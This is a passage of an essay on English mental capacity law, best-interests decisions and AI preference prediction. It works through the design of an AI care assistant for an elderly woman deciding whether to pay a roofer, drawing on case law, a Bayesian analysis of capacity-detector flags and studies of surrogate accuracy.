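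Assessors should apply the functional test before they consider the diagnosis. Mrs Justice Theis addressed this in a 2025 appeal about a man known as CT, whom a lower court had declared unable to decide where to live or what care to have. According to Mental Health Law Online's *Case (Insight and capacity). CT v London Borough of Lambeth*, the first judge was wrong to require CT to know his psychiatric diagnoses and their consequences. That requirement is circular, since a man who disputes his diagnosis would fail the test because of the diagnosis. An assistant that starts from "mild cognitive impairment" and searches the conversation for confirming signs would make a similar mistake.

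### One decision at one time

A level of impairment, such as "mild" or "moderate", cannot show which decisions the woman is able to make, though it may be useful for choosing how slowly her care assistant talks. The assistant probably has a user profile, and a designer may want to put a level in it. The planning model in *MEMOR-E* used an estimated stage of this kind.

Local Government Lawyer's *A Welsh white leopard?* discusses the real case of a woman known as SJ. All the professionals who had assessed her agreed that she could conduct a court case but could not make decisions about her care, her residence or the management of her diabetes. A single level of ability cannot describe such different findings. Her own lawyers later doubted that she could conduct the case, so even an agreed finding about one decision may need to be reviewed.

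Judges have also had to work out which choices count as separate decisions. In *Re A* and *Re B*, decided together in 2019, the Court of Protection, which hears cases about adults who may lack capacity, separated the decision to use the internet and social media from the decision to have contact with other people. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, a person deciding about internet use must understand, among other things, that what she shares may spread widely, that privacy settings can limit this, and that the people she meets online may be lying about who they are or may exploit her. The court put these points in everyday words. Judges have also stressed that the threshold for capacity should not become unrealistically high, because so much of ordinary life is now online.

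In *Re AA* (2021), described in the same summary, a man's online behaviour had exposed him to serious risk, but with support and education he came to understand the dangers better. The court concluded that he had gained capacity to use the internet and that intrusive daily monitoring of his devices was no longer proportionate. If the only record of his capacity had been a profile field filled in two years earlier, the monitoring might well have continued.

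Lists of relevant information can become rigid in the same way. *When AI Becomes A Friend* (Bolwig, 2026) notes that the Court of Appeal has since warned against treating such a list as a fixed checklist, because the information has to fit the specific person and decision. Applying this to AI companions, Bolwig argues that the cases on internet use do not provide a ready-made test of "capacity to use AI". Checking train times with a chatbot differs from confiding in one for hours every day. For companionship, she suggests, it may be relevant whether the person understands that the system isn't human, that it can simulate affection without feeling any, and that its answers may be wrong and may influence their decisions about money, health or family.

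Bolwig expects that the first reported cases may concern some other decision that an AI has influenced, such as a transfer of money. Suppose the woman's speaker wrongly tells her that the roofer's firm is well established, and she pays him for that reason. People often act on bad advice, and doing so is not in itself evidence of incapacity. It becomes relevant if an impairment leaves her unable to understand or weigh the possibility that the speaker is wrong, and she pays as a result. An assistant can therefore contribute to a problem that someone later asks it to detect.

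### When somebody has reason to doubt

In September 2026, in *TDB v London Borough of Haringey*, the Court of Appeal rejected an argument similar to one a designer might make about the presumption of capacity. The designer might argue that because the law assumes she can decide, the assistant is free to do nothing more than pay the roofer and keep quiet.

T is a 25-year-old autistic man with severe anxiety and a history of exploitation. Haringey council assessed his care needs in December 2024. According to Mondaq's report of the case, the council recorded that he "lacks capacity in understanding relationships/sexual relationships". It based this on "information shared" by the agency that ran his placement, and nobody assessed his capacity during the process. When T's mother challenged this on his behalf, the council replied that the presumption of capacity made an assessment unnecessary,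 even though it had already recorded that he lacked capacity.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) quotes the main passages of the judgment. Lord Justice Baker held that whenever there is reason to doubt the capacity of someone whose care needs a council is assessing, an appropriately qualified professional must assess it before the council completes its work. He reasoned partly from the Care Act 2014's concept of well-being, which includes a person's control over day-to-day life. A council can't judge how much control someone has, or help that person take part in decisions, without knowing which decisions they can make. The judge accepted that this might mean more work and some extra cost for councils.

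An earlier employment case, *Royal Bank of Scotland v AB* (2020), which Ruck Keene quotes, contains the same idea in general terms. Where there is legitimate doubt about capacity, using the presumption of capacity to avoid an assessment fails to respect autonomy "in a different way".

*TDB* is about councils and their social workers, and it does not make the maker of a care assistant an assessor. But a council that supplies an assistant to somebody whose needs it is assessing may find reasons for doubt in the logs, which it would then find hard to ignore. Set-up screens carry a related risk. When a daughter ticks "cannot manage money", she is sharing information. If the software stores her tick as a fact about her mother's capacity, it repeats what Haringey did.

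People who are worried about someone can be too quick to doubt that person's capacity. In *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020), the Court of Protection accepted that the instinct to protect vulnerable people is healthy, but held that it must never override their right to make their own decisions when they have capacity. Only "cogent and well-reasoned analysis" can displace the presumption of capacity.

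### The payment to the roofer

The decision in the payment episode is whether to send this man £1,800 this afternoon. Asking whether she can manage her finances is too broad, because she may be unable to compare pension funds and still know what a roof repair is.

| Ability | What it means for this payment | What the assistant can observe | What it may ask or offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | She knows that the money goes to a man she has never paid, for work on the roof, and that she may not get it back | The amount, the new payee and her own account of the job, but not the state of the roof | What is he going to do for the money? |
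| Retain | She keeps this in mind until she has decided | Whether she loses the thread during the conversation | To go over the main points again |
| Use or weigh | She compares the risk of losing £1,800 with the risk of leaving the roof as it is | The reasons that she gives aloud, but not those that she keeps to herself | What would you do if he took the money and didn't come back? |
| Communicate | She makes her choice known | Speech that the software recognises | Another way to answer, or a call to somebody who knows how she speaks |

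Suppose she answers that her neighbour used the same man, that she would be furious to lose the money, but that water is coming through the bedroom ceiling and she wants it stopped. She has considered the risks of paying and of not paying. The price may still be too high, but her answer gives no reason to doubt her capacity. Suppose instead she answers that her husband, who died eleven years ago, will sort it out with the man when he gets home from work. She may be relying on a false belief that bears directly on the payment, and somebody should talk to her.

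Most answers will be less clear than these. She might only say "It's for the roof, I told you." She may understand fully and be a little irritated, or she may be repeating a phrase that the roofer gave her. A leading question makes her answer even harder to interpret. If the speaker asks whether she realises that this could be a scam, "yes" is the easiest way to end the conversation. Open questions give her more room, but they also have to cover the relevant consequences of the decision. Solicitors Journal's *London Borough of Camden v BW* describes a 2026 ruling in which the Court of Protection found an experienced psychiatrist's capacity assessment inadequate, although no other expert had contradicted it. The psychiatrist had not explored one consequence of the decision, the loss of a placement, with the 27-year-old woman concerned. A language model can likewise ask 20 fluent questions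 about the roofer and leave out what happens to her heating bill if the £1,800 is gone.

She may also decline to answer. Karim and Hurst's *Presumption of capacity* discusses *Macpherson v Sunderland City Council* (2025), in which Mrs Justice Theis found that a woman had capacity to conduct her own court proceedings despite challenging behaviour. Strong views and uncooperative conduct do not amount to incapacity, as New Law Journal (2025) also stresses in its report of the case. So replying "mind your own business" does not show that she lacks capacity. If the assistant releases the money only after satisfactory replies, it makes her prove her capacity, which the law does not require. The assistant may ask, explain and offer help, but it cannot hold her silence against her.

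Blocking the payment for weeks could also leave her in dispute with an honest tradesman. Under section 7 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person who lacks capacity to contract for necessary goods or services must still pay a reasonable price for them once she has received them. If the roof really leaked and the man mended it, she probably owes him something, whether or not an assessor finds that she has capacity.

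Even a perfect test of capacity would miss some of the danger. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Protecting autonomy* (2026) reports the case of X, a woman who had escaped an abusive husband and then booked a flight back to him. The police accepted that she could understand, retain and communicate the relevant information, but believed that threats and family pressure had overwhelmed her ability to act on her own judgement. They feared that her husband would kill her. Mr Justice Hayden granted a short travel ban to give her "some breathing space", not to decide for her. He used the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, which is separate from the Mental Capacity Act. She later worked with the police and support agencies, and accepted that the journey would probably have ended in her death.

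The roofer's return at four o'clock might put much milder pressure on the woman with the assistant. She could understand every fact about the payment and still be too frightened of him to refuse. The assistant should therefore ask about pressure separately, preferably when he is out of earshot. *Re X* offers some support for a pause that lets a person decide freely. It does not authorise a company to impose one, because a judge made that order on detailed evidence of a threat to life, and X had a lawyer at the later hearing.

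### What software measures

Software for detecting incapacity could use several kinds of data. Speech analysis uses features such as pauses, word choice and sentence length. Developers usually train it on recordings of people with and without a diagnosis, so it estimates whether a speaker belongs with the diagnosed group. A memory quiz measures memory. The *MEMOR-E* test measured how well software recognised the simulated mistakes of fictional patients. None of these results shows whether a real person can weigh up a particular decision, such as one that sets the loss of £1,800 against a leaking roof.

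The scores may still tell us something about capacity, because people with severe dementia fail the functional test for more decisions than people without dementia. But judging capacity by a score alone would mean inferring incapacity from a condition, which section 2 rules out. It would also cause predictable errors. A woman who has had a stroke may struggle to find words and yet know exactly what she wants. Another may chat fluently without understanding anything she is told. Somebody speaking her second language, or without her dentures, could pause in the same way as a person with memory loss.

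A language model that analyses her answers about the roofer comes closer to the legal test. It could check whether she mentioned the risk of losing the money, or contradicted herself about what the man was going to do. To test such a model, researchers would need conversations about real decisions, and trained assessors would have to judge whether each person had capacity to make the decision discussed, without seeing the model's output. A study that used diagnoses as the correct answers would only show whether the model can predict diagnoses. Assessors can also be wrong, as the psychiatrist's failure in *Camden v BW* shows, so even if a model agreed with them nine times in ten, researchers would not know how often it was right about capacity.

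An assessment based on logs alone would be weaker still. Karim and Hurst report that in *Macpherson* the court gave only limited weight to expert evidence based solely on papers. A model that infers incapacity from six months of late bills and repeated questions also relies only on records, and it lacks the expert's training and cannot be cross-examined.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose, generously, that a detector flags 90 per cent of the decisions people make without capacity and passes 90 per cent of those they make with it. Suppose also that people lack capacity in 5 per cent of the decisions it checks. All these figures are invented.

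Out of 1,000 decisions, people make 50 without capacity, and the detector flags 45 of them. They make the other 950 with capacity, and it wrongly flags 95 of those. That gives 140 flags, of which 45 are correct. In symbols, where *F* is a flag and *L* is a lack of capacity:

P(*L* | *F*) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

About 32 per cent of the flags are correct, and the rest fall on people who can make the decision. This happens because decisions made with capacity are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among decisions made without it.

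The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how often people make decisions without capacity. If they make only 1 per cent of decisions without capacity, about 8 per cent of the flags are correct. At 10 per cent, half are correct, and at 20 per cent, about 69 per cent. The detector's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to work out how likely a flag is to be correct, and the rate of incapacity probably differs between choosing lunch and signing a loan. A maker that tests its product on equal numbers of people with and without capacity will find that 90 per cent of the flags are correct, but customers who use it to check everyday decisions will get a much lower percentage.

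Under the original assumptions, a device that never flagged anything would be right 95 per cent of the time, more often than the detector. But it would miss all 50 decisions that might need help, while the detector misses five. Whether the detector is worth having depends on what happens after a flag. Making 95 needless offers to explain something again may be acceptable if it means reaching 45 people who need the explanation, but needlessly blocking 95 payments or sending 95 messages to daughters would be much harder to defend.

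Repeating the test helps little when the second check is likely to repeat the first one's errors. A detector that misreads a woman's slow speech will probably misread it again five minutes later, and the second flag then adds almost no information. If the two checks made errors independently, two flags in a row would raise the probability from 32 to about 81 per cent.

### What a flag can justify

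A flag is a good reason to offer more help. The assistant can explain the payment again in shorter sentences, turn down the television or, if the decision can wait, suggest that she rest first. It can also offer to bring in someone she trusts. This is consistent with the principle that she should have all practicable help before anyone treats her as unable to decide. She can turn the help down, and if the flag was false, she has usually lost only a few minutes.

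It can also justify asking a human to look into her capacity, provided that the request describes what the assistant observed. An assessor can ask her about "She said twice that her late husband would deal with the builder", but can neither check "capacity risk 0.81" nor discuss it with her. Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects people from liability for some acts of care or treatment without consent, but only if they first take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity, and reasonably believe that she does and that the act is in her best interests. A conversation with her could be such a step, but a daughter's glance at a notification hardly counts as one. Even if these conditions are met, section 5 may not cover holding a bank payment, because that may not be an act of care or treatment.

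A flag cannot establish that the woman lacks capacity. At 32 per cent, it falls short of the balance of probabilities. Even a higher figure would not show what she failed to understand or weigh in this decision, because it would describe a large group of decisions. So the software should not write "lacks capacity" into her profile or hand her account to her daughter because of a flag. If nobody is free to speak to her before four o'clock, the flag alone does not justify stopping the payment, although separate signs of fraud or pressure might.

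If somebody does talk to her and concludes, with reasons, that she cannot make this decision even with help, whoever then decides for her has to follow the rules on best interests in section 4. The conclusion covers only the payment to the roofer that afternoon. Her reason for refusing the tablet that evening suggests that she can weigh that decision.

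## Best interests, and how to estimate what a person would want

Suppose an assessor has talked to the 81-year-old woman about the roofer and concluded, with reasons, that she cannot make this decision even with help. Someone else now has to make it, and could follow any one of at least four standards.

*Objective welfare* means a person's health, safety, comfort and money, judged as they would be for anyone. English judges once came close to this standard. *Freedom isn't free* (Birchley and Finnerty, 2026) recounts that they used professional medical opinion to assess best interests and gave little weight to the patient's own opinion. Writers on medical ethics often still use "best interest" in roughly this sense. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes it as choosing what would benefit the patient most, based on what a reasonable person would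 prefer.

*Substituted judgement* means making the decision the person would have made if she were able to. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a factual question about what she would have chosen in these circumstances and a moral claim that others should act on the answer.

The best-interests test in section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* is a compromise between an objective test and substituted judgement, which means deciding as the person would have decided. In the 1990s the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, preferred a best-interests test with a strong element of substituted judgement. According to the Act's official notes, the test is still objective. The decision-maker balances all the relevant circumstances, and no factor has automatic priority.

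*Will and preferences* is a standard linked to Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which guarantees equal recognition before the law. In *General comment No. 1*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2014) interprets the article to mean that others should support a person in deciding and then respect what she wants. If they cannot establish what she wants after significant efforts, they should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences.

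### One roof, four answers

With some further invented facts, the standards lead to different decisions. The roof leaks only into the spare room. The woman likes the roofer and wants him to start today. A surveyor thinks the damp will spread to her bedroom unless the whole slope is replaced, which would cost £3,500. For thirty years before her memory began to fail, she refused to spend anything on the spare room. She put a bucket under the drip and said the money was for her daughter. She usually follows explanations better in the morning.

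| Standard | What the decision-maker asks | A likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective welfare | What would keep her safe, dry and solvent? | Turn the roofer away and replace the whole slope |
| Best interests under section 4 | What is best for her, all things considered, including her past and present wishes? | Put the bucket out and go through it with her again in the morning |
| Substituted judgement | What would she have chosen if she were able to? | Keep the bucket and repair nothing |
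| Will and preferences | What does she want, once she has support? | Pay the roofer £1,800, after explaining the risks and checking that he isn't deceiving or frightening her |

Another careful person could apply section 4 and pay for a temporary patch. The evidence for the third answer also needs checking, because it may come from her daughter, who stands to inherit the money.

Working out what is in a person's best interests can take a lot of work, as the case of Manuela Sykes shows. She had dementia and was living in care, but had consistently wished to live for as long as possible in the flat that had been her home for 60 years. Donnelly (2016) recounts in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* that the local authority, an independent psychiatrist, her nieces and her religious adviser all thought, on balance, that she should stay in care. District Judge Eldergill instead sent her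 home for a one-month trial. He accepted that it would quite likely fail, but thought she would never get another chance. The court also openly considered her limited money and the strain on her elderly carer.

Other judges have given such wishes much less weight. In *RB v Brighton and Hove City Council*, a man had consistently wanted to live in the community, but the Court of Appeal held that detaining him was in his best interests because it was necessary to stop him from seriously injuring himself. Donnelly objects that the court did not look for a workable arrangement closer to what he wanted.

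### The section 4 checklist

Section 4 contains a list of duties for "the person making the determination". An assistant could help with several of them.

| What section 4 requires | What an assistant could contribute | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Not to decide merely from her age, appearance, condition or behaviour | Very little, and a profile that begins with her diagnosis invites the mistake | Look for such assumptions in their own thinking and in the software |
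| To consider all the relevant circumstances they know of | Dates, amounts, doses and earlier conversations | Decide which of these are relevant |
| To consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when | A record of when she follows explanations best | Judge whether she will recover and whether the decision can wait |
| To permit and encourage her to take part, and help her to do so | Shorter sentences, pictures, repetition | Talk to her and be willing to change the plan |
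| Not to be motivated by a desire to bring about her death, where the treatment is life-sustaining | Nothing | Examine their motives |
| To consider her past and present wishes and feelings, and in particular written statements from when she had capacity | The statement itself, and a dated record of what she says now | Interpret her distress or silence, and decide how much each wish counts |
| To consider the beliefs, values and other factors that would have influenced her | Old letters, spending patterns, a prediction | Check these against what people know of her |
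| To consult anyone she has named, her carers, and any attorney or deputy, where practicable and appropriate | A list of the people she chose, and a message to them | Listen, and allow for what each of them stands to gain |
| To believe reasonably that the decision is in her best interests | Evidence for or against that belief | Hold the belief and answer for it |

The same duties apply to an attorney, someone she has appointed to act for her under a lasting power of attorney. They also apply when a decision-maker reasonably but wrongly believes that she lacks capacity.

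Consultation is easy to neglect when an assistant handles many small matters. According to the notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, there may be no time to consult anyone in an emergency, and there is no need to consult about whether a person watches television. But people must consult about non-urgent minor decisions that together become significant. If an assistant postpones every purchase a woman asks for, no single delay matters much, but after three months she has lost control of her shopping. Someone therefore has to review the accumulated decisions as well as the individual ones.

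A decision under section 4 is also limited to options that someone will pay for. Birchley and Finnerty analysed interviews and group discussions with 27 patients, relatives and health professionals, and interviews with 38 lawyers. One lawyer had clients who had spent decades in hospital because no community provider would take them or because there was no money. If a council can no longer afford a visiting carer and offers an assistant instead, the assistant may well be in the woman's best interests compared with no help, but that would not show that it is a good substitute for the carer.

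### The case against deciding for other people

The UN Committee wants governments to abolish *substitute decision-making*. *Legal capacity* is the ability to hold and exercise rights and duties. Substitute decision-making arrangements remove a person's legal capacity, even if only for one decision; allow someone else to appoint her decision-maker, even against her will; and base decisions on her supposed objective interests. *Mental capacity* means a person's decision-making skills, and the Committee's central claim is that weak skills never justify removing legal capacity.

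The Committee therefore rejects the functional test that English law uses. It argues that authorities apply such tests in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and that assessors presume to know the inner workings of a person's mind and deny her a basic right if she fails. Other adults may make foolish decisions without first passing a test. The Committee accepts that people need protection from fear, threats and deception, but insists that this protection respect their right to take risks and make mistakes. It also points out that substitute decision-makers usually gain access to much personal information, as would anyone who reads an assistant's logs.

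The Committee does not consider it enough to offer people support while keeping guardianship in place. Its view is not legally binding, as Birchley and Finnerty note, but the Committee has maintained it. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes the Committee's concern about the large number of disabled people under guardianship in Finland.

Donnelly agrees that the Act gives too little weight to people's wishes, and she would replace the term "best interests" with the language of rights. But she argues that some substitute decisions are unavoidable, because good support depends on trust and a decision may be due before trust has developed. Manipulation can also leave someone unable to decide autonomously even with support. She gives the example of a person who lives in extreme self-neglect, rejects all help and refuses to communicate. Going along with that refusal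 may show indifference to the person's dignity.

Donnelly's sharpest objection is to the idea of a "best interpretation" of someone's will. The philosopher Eva Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, with profound impairments. When Sesha is ill, neither her mother nor her devoted long-time carer can tell what hurts. They still have to do something, but if they called it Sesha's preference, they would be claiming knowledge they lack. Donnelly thinks the law should admit that somebody else is deciding, so that others can supervise how that power is used. This is especially important for software, because a screen that reads "her preference: pay, 87%" makes another party's guess look like the woman's own decision.

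Interpreting what a person wants can also help to change what they want. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, argues for this reason that "best" cannot just mean "most accurate". For example, if an assistant tells the woman every evening that she likes an early night, she may eventually come to like one.

According to *The theorisation of ‘best interests’ in bioethical accounts of decision-making*, defenders of best interests value the standard because it keeps attention on the most vulnerable party and leaves room for individual circumstances. Critics say this flexibility makes the standard so vague that a decision-maker can rely on almost any factor. Birchley and Finnerty describe a proposal from the Essex Autonomy Project that would keep the standard but add a presumption that the decision should follow the person's wishes if others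 can reasonably find them out. Anyone who wanted to depart from those wishes would need to justify it. In the roof case, the daughter would have to explain why her mother should not have the roofer, which seems a better starting point than asking her mother to justify wanting him.

### What she has said in advance

All these standards except objective welfare require someone to find out what the woman wants or would have wanted. The best evidence is usually an instruction she gave to guide such decisions. In England and Wales, sections 24 to 26 of the Act make an advance refusal of medical treatment binding if it is valid and applies to the situation. Her instruction in spring to hold payments to strangers is not a refusal of treatment, so if she loses capacity to decide about a payment, it counts as a written statement under section 4. The decision-maker must consider it, and according to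 the official notes, a well-thought-out statement is expected to carry particular weight.

That instruction is also a form of *self-binding*, in which someone asks others to ignore what she will say later. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him when the Sirens sang. It is hard to tell the weakness she foresaw from an honest change of mind. A usable instruction would cover this in advance: "Hold any first payment over £500 for a day, even if I'm cross. My neighbour can release it. If I tell you on two separate days that I don't want this rule any more, drop it."

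The UN Committee supports advance planning and says the person should decide when a directive starts and stops, without any assessment of her mental capacity. It also says people may end a support arrangement at any time, which is hard to combine with self-binding. The two-day rule is a compromise because it lets her end the arrangement, but not during a phone call from a fraudster.

Most people leave no such instructions. Only about 30 per cent of adults in the United States take part in advance care planning (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020, *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?*). Directives may also be too vague to guide the decision that comes up, or too specific to cover it.

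### Predicting what she would choose

Past behaviour can fill some gaps, but it rarely has only one explanation. Someone who put a bucket under a leak for thirty years might have been devoted to a daughter, short of money, or married to a man who refused to hire builders. Official records are also limited by what their writers choose to include. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often underdocument the preferences of marginalised patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which the paper attributes to mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on those orders could wrongly predict that patients who distrust hospitals want every possible treatment.

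In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health and values, and ask what treatment they would want in various imagined situations. A statistical model would find patterns in the answers. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter her characteristics and get the probability that she would want a given treatment. Rid and Wendler suggested using the result as an aid to discussion, as a default that a relative could reject, or as a stronger default that applied unless there was compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

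McElfresh and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a hypothetical program that predicts, with 94 per cent confidence, that a woman in a coma would want to stay alive. The prediction is based partly on her being strongly religious, because 97 per cent of strongly religious users want life-sustaining treatment whatever happens, but she may belong to the other 3 per cent. Critics of such predictors also argue that even a correct prediction fails to respect her if it is based on what people like her want and ignores her own reasons.

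Earp and colleagues designed the *personalised* patient preference predictor to meet that criticism. They would further train a large language model on a person's emails, blog posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the idea. The model's output might cite a 1990 email in which a man told a friend, whose father could not communicate after a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that. His family would need to check that the email exists, because language models can invent quotations, and could then judge whether he meant it. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype.

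### How accurate relatives and predictors are

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a *surrogate*, the person who decides for a patient, by asking someone with capacity what they would want in an imagined illness and separately asking a relative to predict the answers. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* brings together studies of this kind that include some form of cognitive impairment. In the most relevant AI study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) tried several machine-learning methods on survey data.

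| Predictor | Design | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and other surrogates (Sulmasy, 1994) | 50 pairs, several illnesses including brain disease | 67% on average, 57–81% depending on the scenario |
| Relatives and other surrogates (Matheis-Kraft, 1997) | 60 pairs, a scenario of permanent confusion | 63% on average, 17–97% depending on the scenario |
| Surrogates across the dementia-related studies | Studies that reported percentage agreement | Median 71%, middle half 64–75%, full range 33–100% |
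| Machine-learning model (Starke and colleagues) | Survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland | Up to 70.6% on average |

The model and the relatives score about the same, but they were tested on different questions about different people. A fair comparison would test both on the same people's answers. Earp and colleagues also cite a language model that used interviews to predict people's general preferences, attitudes and values, but not their medical choices. It was about 85 per cent accurate, which they describe as close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks.

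*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* contains the much harsher claim that surrogates do no better than chance. Two correct answers in three is better than a coin toss, but a more useful comparison is always predicting the most common choice. If 70 per cent of people would refuse a treatment, always predicting refusal would be right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy figures for relatives and software mean little until researchers compare them with this baseline.

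Discussion seems to help surrogates predict what a patient would want. In Sulmasy's study, surrogates who had already discussed preferences with the patient were markedly more accurate. In Matheis-Kraft's study, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher predicted better than those who did not. But according to a review that *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites, about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences unpredictably, so an accurate prediction can later become wrong.

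Most of this evidence concerns life-sustaining treatment. None of the studies tested whether anyone could predict what a woman would want done about a roofer, a tablet or a night-time call to her daughter. But for everyday decisions like these, she can usually still be asked.

### An AI agent as a trainee proxy

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) let people try out an AI acting as their own proxy, in four workshops with 15 participants whose average age was 53. Each participant chose the activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last few weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. In each scenario, they decided whether they would want CPR, the emergency attempt to restart a stopped heart, before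 seeing the recommendation and reasons given by ACPAgent, a program built on the language model GPT-4o. The program added their answers and comments from each round to the prompt for the next.

After reading the program's reasons, participants agreed with 65 of its 75 recommendations (86.7 per cent). But the individual choices that Sim and colleagues list show that only 56 recommendations (75 per cent) matched what the participant had already chosen. In nine of the 19 mismatches, the participant then said that the recommendation fitted what they would want.

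In those nine cases the participants may have noticed something they had overlooked, or they may have given up their own view because the explanation was fluent. Either way, the 86.7 per cent figure does not measure how well the program predicted their choices. Much of the 75 per cent agreement also seems to have come from the scenarios. A fixed rule that recommended CPR in the first two scenarios and not in the last three would have matched 53 of the 75 choices (71 per cent) without any information about the participants, although that rule was chosen with the results already known.

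The discussions afterwards revealed more about what people want from such a program. Participants imagined it as a way to draw out their preferences, a teaching tool, a legal proxy that would defend their wishes, or a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, so their alternative to a poor predictor might be a stranger. All the participants could still correct the program, which a person who has lost capacity may be unable to do. One participant pointed out that the scenarios left out dementia.

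### When she enjoys what she once refused

Suppose that at 81 the woman dictates a statement that nobody is to give her a machine for company if her memory goes, because she would rather be lonely than fooled. Five years later she has dementia and can no longer weigh up the question. Someone has switched on the speaker's companion mode, and she laughs with it at breakfast and asks for it when it is off.

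Ronald Dworkin, who held that a person's values from before dementia give her life its meaning, would probably have switched the companion off. In *Life's Dominion* (1993) he discussed Margo, a happy woman with Alzheimer's disease, and supposed that she had earlier signed a refusal of life-saving treatment. He argued that the refusal should still be honored. The woman with the speaker also wrote her statement for this situation, while she understood what she was giving up. If later enjoyment can cancel such a statement, people can't reliably refuse in advance anything they might come to like. Her laughter is also weak evidence that the companion is good for her, because the manufacturer designed it to be enjoyable.

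The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied to Dworkin in 1995 that the patient's present interests should come first. People who write directives know little about what life with dementia will be like for them, and many do not think of their lives as a story that needs a fitting end. The woman was guessing at 81 about what she would want, and at 86 she is the one who would sit in a silent kitchen, unable to remember why. Agnieszka Jaworska's argument that people with dementia can still value things strengthens Dresser's case, because the woman may care about the conversations as well as enjoy them.

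Section 4 requires the decision-maker to consider both past and present wishes, so it does not settle the dispute. The UN Committee seems to lean towards present wishes, because it wants people to follow advance wishes when the person may be unable to communicate, and this woman communicates clearly.

A predictor can't settle the argument either. Earp and colleagues want to know what patients preferred when they were last autonomous, so a model trained on her old emails would predict that she wants the companion switched off. Even if that prediction were perfectly accurate, it would only restate one side of the argument. Earp and colleagues accept that a patient's current attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right.

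It helps to consider why she refused earlier and how following that refusal would affect her now. She objected to being fooled. Her family could arrange more visits, have the speaker remind her plainly that it is a machine, and see whether she still asks for it. If she does, taking it away would distress her nearly every day for the sake of a value she no longer seems to hold, so her present wish should probably be followed. With the payment hold, a day's delay does her little harm, and her annoyance is just what she foresaw when she asked for the hold, so her earlier request should stand. A rule that always favored the latest wish, or always the written one, would therefore fail her in one of the two cases.

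### Why a correct prediction is not consent

Suppose a woman leaves her blood-pressure tablet in the tray one evening, and a predictor that is never wrong calculates that she would agree to take it if she thought about it for ten minutes. She has still said no, so the assistant may give her something to think about, but it may not crush the tablet into her tea.

Consent gives another person a permission they did not have before, and the person who gives it can attach conditions or take it back. Predicting what someone is likely to do does not give that permission, so even a pollster who can forecast a voter's choice perfectly is not allowed to fill in her ballot.

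Funer and Hempeler apply the same distinction to advance directives, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A person who signs a directive makes a decision, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. If a model infers the same preference from her emails, the inference is evidence of what she wants, not a decision she has made.

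Predictors belong in decisions for people who lack capacity. These people can't consent, so an accurate guess at what they would want is better than an inaccurate one. Funer and Hempeler set out a widely accepted order for surrogates in medicine: follow the wishes the patient expressed; failing that, the wishes she would presumably have had; and failing both, her best interests. Predictors can help with presumed wishes. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using them to improve best-interests decisions too. Under section 4, a prediction could be evidence of the patient's beliefs and values, which a human would then weigh with everything else.

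She could also consent to the use of the predictor by asking her daughter to consult it one day. That would authorise the method, but she might still have hated some of the results. She could not make the software her attorney in England and Wales, because section 10 of the Act allows only an adult or, for property and money, a trust corporation.

Prediction may be better used to help the 81-year-old woman decide while she still can. McElfresh and colleagues imagine one program that uses its model only to choose which questions to ask, and gives doctors the person's own answers. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion from two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that a personalised predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to approve or correct. The assistant could do this with the woman now. It might read her a draft sentence, "Don't spend money on the spare room,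 it's for my daughter," and she might answer that this was her husband's rule and she always wanted the roof mended.

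## Whom the assistant works for

The assistant has to know a good deal about the 81-year-old woman's money, marriage and daughter to draft a statement about the spare room. Other people also have claims on the assistant. Her daughter may pay the subscription, the council may have supplied the sensors, and a company runs the software and can change it overnight. If they want different things, somebody has to decide whose interests come first.

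*Loyalty* to the person means that the people who design and run the assistant put her interests ahead of their own and everyone else's when they decide how it treats her. Loyalty is different from doing whatever she says and from being useful to the people around her.

### Loyalty, obedience and benefit to others

The law already has a model for this kind of loyalty. A *fiduciary* is someone, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, who must act with loyalty and care towards a person who relies on them, the *principal*. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains how engineers could build software that keeps to such duties.

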